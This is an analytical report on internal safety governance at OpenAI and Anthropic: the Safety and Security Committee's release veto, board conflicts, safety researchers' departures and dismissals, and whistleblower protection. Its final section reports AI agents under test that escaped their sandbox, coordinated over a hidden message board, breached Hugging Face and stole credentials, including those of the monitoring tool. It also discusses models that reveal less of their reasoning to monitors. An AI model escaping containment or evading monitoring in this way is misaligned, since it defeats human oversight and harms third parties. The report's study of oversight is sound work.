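OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the closest thing to a working safety veto inside a frontier developer. It can halt any release, whereas Anthropic's trust can block a model only in special cases. The SSC's chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware have backed its powers since October 2025.

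### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI formed the committee in the months after its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned five days later. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was a director at the time, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

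Most of the sworn evidence on this episode comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted Altman out, testified by video that the board was not confident it had enough information to make good decisions. Courthouse News reports that this worried her more as the technology advanced, because the stakes were about to rise.

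Lawyers for Musk, who owns the OpenAI competitor xAI, used her testimony to argue that the nonprofit could not control its chief executive. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

Vetoing one release is much less disruptive than removing a chief executive. Few employees would threaten to resign over a three-week delay, and investors would barely notice. So a committee might succeed with a veto where the 2023 board, despite its formal power, failed with a dismissal. McCauley's complaint about information is harder to address, because a director who doesn't know about a problem has no reason to delay a release.

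### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

The board formed the first Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Its members were four directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman) and five employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine, including Altman, therefore worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman was taking charge of safety weeks after dismantling a team that worked on it.

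This committee would have failed even the mildest test of independence in IEC 61508, because its members included the people who ran the work.

Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee while Altman was still on the committee. In September 2024 the board reorganised the committee with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, as the other members. Altman and the employees left the committee. The new committee had the authority to delay a release, and company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. It had already reviewed the evaluations of o1, a model OpenAI released that month.

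The directors set out its powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI had been trying to change its structure to let investors invest on more ordinary terms. Its first plan, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a charity with a minority stake and no control. Attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits formed there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

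After about a year of review, both offices agreed not to object to a different plan. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation (PBC) and about 26% of its value, then worth $130 billion. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October 2025, and Delaware's are much the same:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
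- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- A separate contract between the company and the nonprofit gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit board. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives everything its directors receive.
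- Within a year, at least one more nonprofit director must serve only on that board.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

The mission-only rule is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, but it doesn't require caution. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director may sincerely believe that people benefit from getting a powerful model sooner. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, complains that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. But the company must publish the OpenAI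 Charter as its guide to carrying out the mission, and long-term safety is one of the Charter's principles, which partly answers the complaint.

The Foundation, however, has a financial incentive not to block releases. It holds a warrant for more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions on releases. Committee members don't receive the shares, so their incentive is weaker than that of an employee with stock options, but the Foundation's charitable budget depends heavily on the company's value.

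The agreement allows a government to go to court on the committee's behalf, and Anthropic's trust has no such backing. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco hears disputes. The nonprofit must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority.

California's officials have limits too. They can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review corporate transactions such as a change of control, not a model release. The chair has a right to the information the company's directors receive, plus any extra safety information shared with them, but this right won't reveal a problem that executives keep from the directors. McCauley's complaint about 2023 was that executives had kept problems from the board.

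### Two formal delays

O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release. Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential, saying only that it could, for example, request delays until certain safeguards were in place.

Kolter was more forthcoming in court. He testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to the trial transcript of 12 May 2026, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He testified that nobody had pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, also reported the formal delays.

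Kolter's testimony deserves considerable weight because he gave it under oath and was in a position to know. But he was also a director of an organisation that Musk accused of losing control of its business, so a record of successful vetoes helped the defence.

OpenAI has not disclosed which two models the committee held back, when, for how long or why. It is also unclear what changed before the models came out, or whether the committee got everything it asked for. Both delays presumably happened in the 20 months between September 2024, when the committee gained this power, and the trial. If they came before the October 2025 restructuring, they are not evidence of how the new contract works.

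The committee's hardest known decision concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated on 1 September 2026 as its first model with critical cyber capabilities, the highest grade in its Preparedness Framework. Two days later, OpenAI began rolling Astra out to selected customers, according to AFP. If the committee's approval right works as the agreement describes, the committee must have approved that release or chosen not to stop it. Its reasons are not public.

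The committee had little written guidance for this decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, set no specific safeguards for critical models because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not done so when it rated Astra critical. In August OpenAI promised to update the framework and described measures such as isolated testing environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. Those measures may be good, but the committee had to decide whether they were enough without a standard agreed in advance, which is when a director most needs an independent expert opinion.

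### What a count of delays can show

Executives have delayed releases at least twice at the committee's request, so it does not simply approve whatever management brings it. Its requests for more data are also encouraging, since they suggest that members read the evidence closely enough to notice when something was missing. There is no comparable public record for Anthropic's trust.

The count can't show whether the committee catches most of the models with serious safety gaps. Suppose it reviewed 20 releases in those 20 months and formally delayed two. Kolter's testimony would be the same whether those two were the only releases with serious gaps or ten had them and the committee let at least eight through.

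To tell these cases apart, an outside assessor would have to examine the same models and judge how many had problems. The committee's own figures would not be enough, even if it reported them honestly.

More delays would not necessarily be better, because teams that expect hard questions may fix problems before the review. Some of the delays over data may have been about small matters, such as a late test report.

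The lack of pushback is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the delays were short and caused little disruption. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, and a request that everyone agrees with doesn't show whether the committee could overrule executives. The real test would be if the committee asked to delay an important model by three months when executives were convinced it was safe and a competitor's launch was a week away. Nothing public shows that the committee has been in that position, although Astra may have come close.

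OpenAI could make the record much more informative without naming any model or revealing a weakness. It could publish how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed, how long each delay lasted and the general type of concern, such as biological risk or inadequate monitoring.

### Shared directors

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, published a report in September 2026 signed by people from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The coalition acknowledges that Kolter's testimony is encouraging. Its main objections concern the people who hold the committee's powers and the help they have.

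When the group wrote, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the exception. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but that power means little if the same people sit on both boards.

On safety matters, a director must ignore shareholders' interests in both roles, so the overlap is less harmful in law than it looks. It still matters in practice, because the same person may approve a revenue forecast that depends on a spring launch and then, as a committee member, have to judge whether the model is ready. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, partly from the company's own chief compliance officer. The training will help them recognise a conflict but won't remove it.

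The coalition also counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Only one of the six, D'Angelo, was on the committee in 2024. He runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large customer of OpenAI, and according to *OpenAI Report Card* he owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The committee is therefore less conflicted than the full board, and replacing D'Angelo would remove its best-documented conflict.

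Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes are proportional to ownership, a removal without the Foundation's support would need about nine-tenths of the shares outside its original 26%. The vote can't remove Kolter from the nonprofit's board, so it poses little threat to the committee itself.

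### Part-time members and borrowed staff

The lack of staff is a bigger problem. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grants but had no chief executive of its own. Kolter confirmed at the trial that it had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier.

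Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff, but he signed the critical report ten months later.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the trial that the nonprofit had no staff working on AI safety research. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company does the research and ensures safety. Lopatto and Field reported from the trial that about 200 people work on safety at the company. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would deal regularly with representatives of its safety teams.

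But the committee has to judge the work of those 200 people. In the terms of IEC 61508 they belong to the project, so an assessor who relies only on their briefings hears only the project's side. The agreement would let the committee borrow some of them, which would help with access and expertise, but they would afterwards return to company managers who influence their pay and promotion.

The Foundation could afford its own experts. It pledged in March 2026 to give out at least $1 billion over the next year (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). Twenty specialists at a generous $1 million each would cost 2% of that.

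### Contracts nobody outside can read

The committee's powers depend on three documents that are not public: the 2024 consent, the contract containing the approval right, and the agreement on staff and resources. The company and the nonprofit must give the approval contract to California's attorney general, so at least one outsider can check it. Other outsiders have to guess what counts as a "safety and security" action.

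The California agreement covers oversight of model "development and deployment", but the veto it describes applies to releases. It is unclear whether the committee must also approve dangerous training runs or the use of unreleased models by OpenAI's own staff. This matters because the models that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so a veto that applies only at release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

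OpenAI has said little in reply, and it did not answer when CalMatters asked for details of the safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. That is reassuring about continuity, but it means the agreements mainly protect existing powers rather than add new ones, and those powers were originally set out in the unpublished consent.

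### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He will attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has worked on testing frontier models for the US government. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and argued that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance.

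In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), one of the committee's most qualified members, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which implies that outsiders should not take the committee's approval on trust.

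Christiano's appointment weakened outside oversight. He remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal is correct, since he would otherwise be testing his own company's models or its competitors'. But few people have his experience, and the government lost one of its evaluators when he joined OpenAI's committee.

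Christiano's appointment also addressed the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director, about seven weeks before the late-October deadline. Delaware's version requires at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano clearly satisfy it. California's version refers to "one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), which, read very literally, could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, when Christiano was not. But the rule was meant to provide another director without a seat on the company's board, so it would be odd to insist on that reading. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, since the other nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards.

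### The annual report

OpenAI's first public report on its progress towards the mission appears to have been due by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found that the company had not published one by early September, and it isn't clear whether it has done so since.

The agreement requires only that the report be fully public and demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply by describing its medical research and charitable grants without mentioning the committee. The coalition wants the report to cover how the committee has used its authority, what staff and money it has, how it learned of safety incidents, and whether its contractual rights would survive an initial public offering, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. Those details would be more useful to the public than the rest of the report, and the attorneys general are well placed to press for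 them.

### How the committee does on the four conditions

On paper the committee does better than any other in-house body at OpenAI or Anthropic. In practice it does well on two of the conditions from the engineering standards and less well on the others:

| Condition | What the agreements provide | What is known in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate management | The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair stays off the company's board | Nine of the 11 nonprofit directors, including Altman, also direct the company |
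| Separate resources | The company supplies staff and technology, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements | No known staff of its own; it relies on company briefings |
| Separate release authority | The committee can halt any release, even one that the risk thresholds allow | Two formal delays, with no resistance |
| Competence | No requirement | Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers, and Nakasone led US Cyber Command |

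A committee of only Kolter and Christiano would come close to the separate internal organisation that IEC 61508 accepts as an assessor where harms could be severe, because they have no role in building the models and answer to a body above the chief executive. But they are probably two of five members, if the rest of the committee is unchanged since 2025. Even a committee with a majority of outsiders would need someone to gather and test the evidence for it.

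The committee can block a model's release, but it does not assess models itself. It reads assessments written by OpenAI's own safety teams, and it can require a better one by withholding approval until it has the information it wants.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These assessors would be most useful to the committee if they could report their findings directly to Kolter rather than through the executives who want a model released.

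## Resignations, dismissals and the freedom to object

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets its evidence from the company's own safety staff, and the executives who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports rely on internal specialists. Both arrangements can work only if those people can report bad news and object to decisions without losing their jobs. Departures are the most visible evidence of whether they can, but they are easy to misread because people leave jobs for many reasons and companies rarely explain why they fired someone.

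### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team the same week. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left.

The eight left for different reasons, and not all by choice. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI fired two others, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what they were accused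 of leaking, and Izmailov had already moved to another kind of research.

Leike's complaint about computing power is the most useful because an outsider with access could check it. If the development side can withhold a safety team's computing power, the team doesn't have separate resources, whatever its leaders' reasons for leaving. OpenAI described the safety team's closure as integrating the group more deeply across its research.

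Kokotajlo gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI later. His choice showed the effect of non-disparagement terms, under which departing employees promise not to criticise the company. When money depends on that promise, former employees' silence is poor evidence that they left happy.

Staff who stayed also had trouble speaking up. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that, after Sam Altman was dismissed and returned, employees had no confidential way to share information with the people investigating his conduct.

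### The head of safety systems leaves

In July 2026, OpenAI announced another integration, putting its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) calls this the latest in a long line of safety exits and team disbandments.

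Not For Private Gain points out that the news of Heidecke's exit came days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The timing can't show that he expected trouble. His exit came with a reorganisation, which is an ordinary reason for an executive to leave.

The new reporting line matters more than his motives. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended it by arguing that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. That is a good argument for the people who design safeguards, who need to be close to the research, but a bad one for those who judge whether the safeguards are good enough, because they now work under an executive who is also responsible for research.

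### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, where he worked on training new models. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

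Giving up the shares makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but he did not accuse Anthropic's in-house bodies of failing. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that he had moved there because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He objected to the race itself, and thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. A better Responsible Scaling Officer or a more active trust could not have met that objection, so his resignation is weak evidence about how well either works.

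Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A senior employee's public agreement with a colleague's resignation statement is better evidence of the freedom to object than the resignation itself, though a junior employee might not have felt as safe.

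### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a 2025 paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. Both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

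The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report syndicated in the *Hindustan Times*. During the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed efforts to build models that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. On 1 September *The Information* published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and the company began looking for the source.

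Investigators suspected Greenblatt and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

The researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them differ from case to case:

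| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He removed sensitive details first, kept his managers informed and had permission to speak to Greenblatt |
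| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and they say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had allegedly mishandled. On 8 October they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. It asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

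OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for that. They also said the company generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

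OpenAI has a reasonable case. Its model designs are worth a great deal to competitors, and an employer has cause for alarm when staff use an unapproved app with self-deleting messages to talk to someone it suspects of a leak. Nobody can now check whether those messages were innocent. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it was protecting. It had also tolerated a lot of criticism before the dismissals. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* records that, according to the researchers' own letter, 394 employees signed a petition calling for slower AI development, and that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so.

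The researchers also have a reasonable case. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI has said the use of Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It has also said it had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which leaves it unclear what she did wrong. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, and METR has since hired him. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

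The public evidence doesn't settle this. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can find a real breach and still be quicker to punish it when the employee has been difficult. To settle it, someone who doesn't answer to the managers involved would have to read the investigation file, and the SSC could do that. The researchers raised the matter with the committee, but the reply OpenAI published on 9 October came from its research leaders.

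### How far a run of departures should shift belief

A count of departures means little without the number of people who could have left. Transformer reported that, of ten people who contributed to a Superalignment grants announcement in December 2023, excluding administrative and communications staff, three were still at OpenAI five months later. That is a heavy loss, but it was in one team after a boardroom crisis.

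A fair comparison would use yearly rates, separate resignations from dismissals, and compare safety researchers with other researchers of similar seniority and length of service at the same company. If both groups leave at the same rate, the cause is probably company-wide, such as a reorganisation or a jump in the share price. A fair comparison would also look at safety researchers across developers, because a well-funded new nonprofit might recruit from all of them at once. Developers have these figures and could publish them without revealing anything about their models.

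Even good figures on departures should usually change a reader's opinion of a developer's oversight only a little. In an example with invented numbers, five of a developer's 30 safety researchers leave in a year. A reader starts out 40% confident that its oversight is weak, and believes that a company has a 30% chance of losing that many people in a year if its oversight is weak and a 20% chance if it is sound. The departures are then 1.5 times as likely under weak oversight, so the odds that oversight is weak go from 40:60 to 60:60, and the reader's confidence should rise to 50%.

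People who leave together often leave for a shared reason, such as a popular manager resigning or a competitor hiring a whole group. The usual mistake is to treat each departure as separate evidence. Multiplying by 1.5 for each of five departures would raise your confidence to about 84%, which is too high if they left for the same reason.

A resignation can justify a bigger shift in confidence if the person gives details. Suppose one of the five gives up unvested shares and describes a particular failure, such as a safety test that managers cancelled. If that has a 12% chance of happening under weak oversight and a 3% chance under sound oversight, the fourfold difference should raise your confidence that oversight is weak from 40% to about 73%. Coxon gave up shares but reported no failure at Anthropic. Leike did describe a failure at OpenAI, the shortage of computing power, so his resignation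 should count for more against OpenAI's oversight at the time than Coxon's does against Anthropic's.

A year without five departures is even weaker evidence. With the same invented figures, it would lower your confidence only from 40% to 37%.

### Who can dismiss the assessor

Dismissal bears on independence more directly than resignation does. Outsiders have to guess at motives to interpret a resignation, but the power to dismiss is part of the company's structure, and anyone who can see the employment terms can check it in advance. An assessor doesn't have separate management if the manager being assessed can fire them. This is true even if that manager never fires anyone, because the assessor knows the risk while writing the report.

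The dispute over METR's access shows how this can arise. Hindustan Times reports that Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak warned internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. Glaese's concern was legitimate, and no public evidence shows that the disagreement led to the dismissal. But OpenAI's safety teams, including the employees who deal with outside investigators, report to her.

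Greenblatt worked on the same investigation under contract to METR. OpenAI could have refused him access or narrowed his task, but it couldn't fire him.

A company can give some of the same protection to insiders. Boards commonly decide on the removal of a chief audit executive, and OpenAI could apply the same rule to anyone who assesses its models or acts as a contact for outside assessors. Managers would have to give the SSC written reasons for a dismissal and wait for its consent, but could suspend the person's access to secrets in the meantime. A real leaker would still lose his job after a short delay. The rule would not stop managers from moving an unwelcome assessor to other work or leaving him out of meetings, and applying it to all of the roughly 200 people who work on safety at OpenAI would be impractical.

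Dismissals can also weaken outside assessment. IEC 61508 requires a company to let its assessor talk to everyone involved, but that is of little use if they are afraid to answer. Korbak says former colleagues have told him and the other two that they now fear talking to outside organisations. He has an obvious interest in that claim, but it is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it themselves.

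### Whistleblower protection and its limits

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Five senators then asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about agreements that might have kept staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. *Letter to OpenAI*, from Senator Schatz's office, also asked whether the company followed the strict non-retaliation policy it imposed on its suppliers.

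Protection of this kind works best when an employee reports a breach of the law to an authority. Many disputes over AI safety don't fit this description. Coxon had seen no wrongdoing to report. Anthropic's internal channel takes reports of possible breaches of its policy, but two executives who judge a risk too leniently may not have breached anything. Balesni and Korbak talked to people at nonprofits, not to a regulator.

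Motive is also hard to prove. An employer accused of retaliation will usually give another reason, as OpenAI has, and an employee who received only a spoken explanation at the time has little to compare that reason with. Written reasons would help honest employers too, by letting them show a court or board that their explanation hadn't changed.

Secrecy is the hardest problem to solve. An employee who thinks a new model design is dangerous can hardly explain why to an outsider without describing the design. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access and told its employees to share information with them, but it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. The dismissed researchers had wanted a clear rule from OpenAI, and Anthropic's rule is clear, but it excludes the subject that worried them most.

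On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they wanted answers by 13 November. Their letter cites a *New York Times* account of internal warnings that a count of resignations would miss. According to that account, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast.

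The lawmakers could not compel a reply. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), that will change on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses and gain subpoena power. A congressional committee would be independent of OpenAI's management, but it would be a poor place to examine trade secrets, and its members have their own reasons for choosing which companies to pursue.

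Outside assessors working inside the company could give staff a better channel for raising concerns. OpenAI signed agreements with its first four on 16 November. The three dismissed researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi agrees that the terms fall short of it but welcomes the agreements as a start. The assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack, where much internal discussion happens, and the company limits whom they may talk to.

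Apollo Research, one of the four, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour and error. But if an employee describes a problem that doesn't appear in the data, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell the public only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

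## How internal oversight performed in the 2026 security incidents

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can use tools and work through a long task by itself. These agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in an environment that OpenAI believed was sealed. They escaped through previously unknown software flaws and worked together on the attack.

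The attack is a good test of in-house oversight because OpenAI's own staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. It was also unrelated to a product launch, which is when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has its veto.

### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

Most of the chronology comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI is known to have known |
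|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left messages for one another on a shared internal service and reached the internet without permission | An internal team that OpenAI hasn't named |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call response staff, who advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5–6 July | The shared service had crashed; staff found that agents had taken control of it, and rebuilt it | Security responders and the leaders in charge of incident response |
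| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Whoever approved the restart, whom OpenAI hasn't named |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Nobody, by OpenAI's account |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data | Staff who did not yet suspect OpenAI's agents |
| 19 July | A new alert led responders to start shutting the tests down | Security responders |
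| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then the public | Executive leadership |

Hugging Face therefore discovered the breach first, though it didn't know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward five days later.

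The advice of 27 June was the clearest missed chance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders had by then found agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. One group of employees had seen the board in May and another in June, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know it existed.

Given what they knew, those leaders were not careless. They closed the route the agents had used, withdrew the shared credentials and told the service's maker about the flaw. But the tests were running again two days after they learned that models under test had seized control of a company system. By early on 8 July the agents were back on the internet by a different route.

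OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses "could" instead of "should".

The alert of 19 July was triggered by the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not by the earlier attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The connection to Hugging Face became clear only when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

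OpenAI had a better detector, software that reads models' written reasoning, and was using it in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably makes the software look too good, because OpenAI improved the software's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

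### Which in-house bodies heard about it

No public evidence shows that the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC knew about the agents' escapes in May, June or early July. OpenAI's report describes both bodies as reviewing the investigation and repairs that followed. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had heard of the earlier failures or played any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

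Executives may have had some warning. According to a *New York Times* account cited by House Democrats, two employees' concerns about monitoring had reached people with the power to stop the tests.

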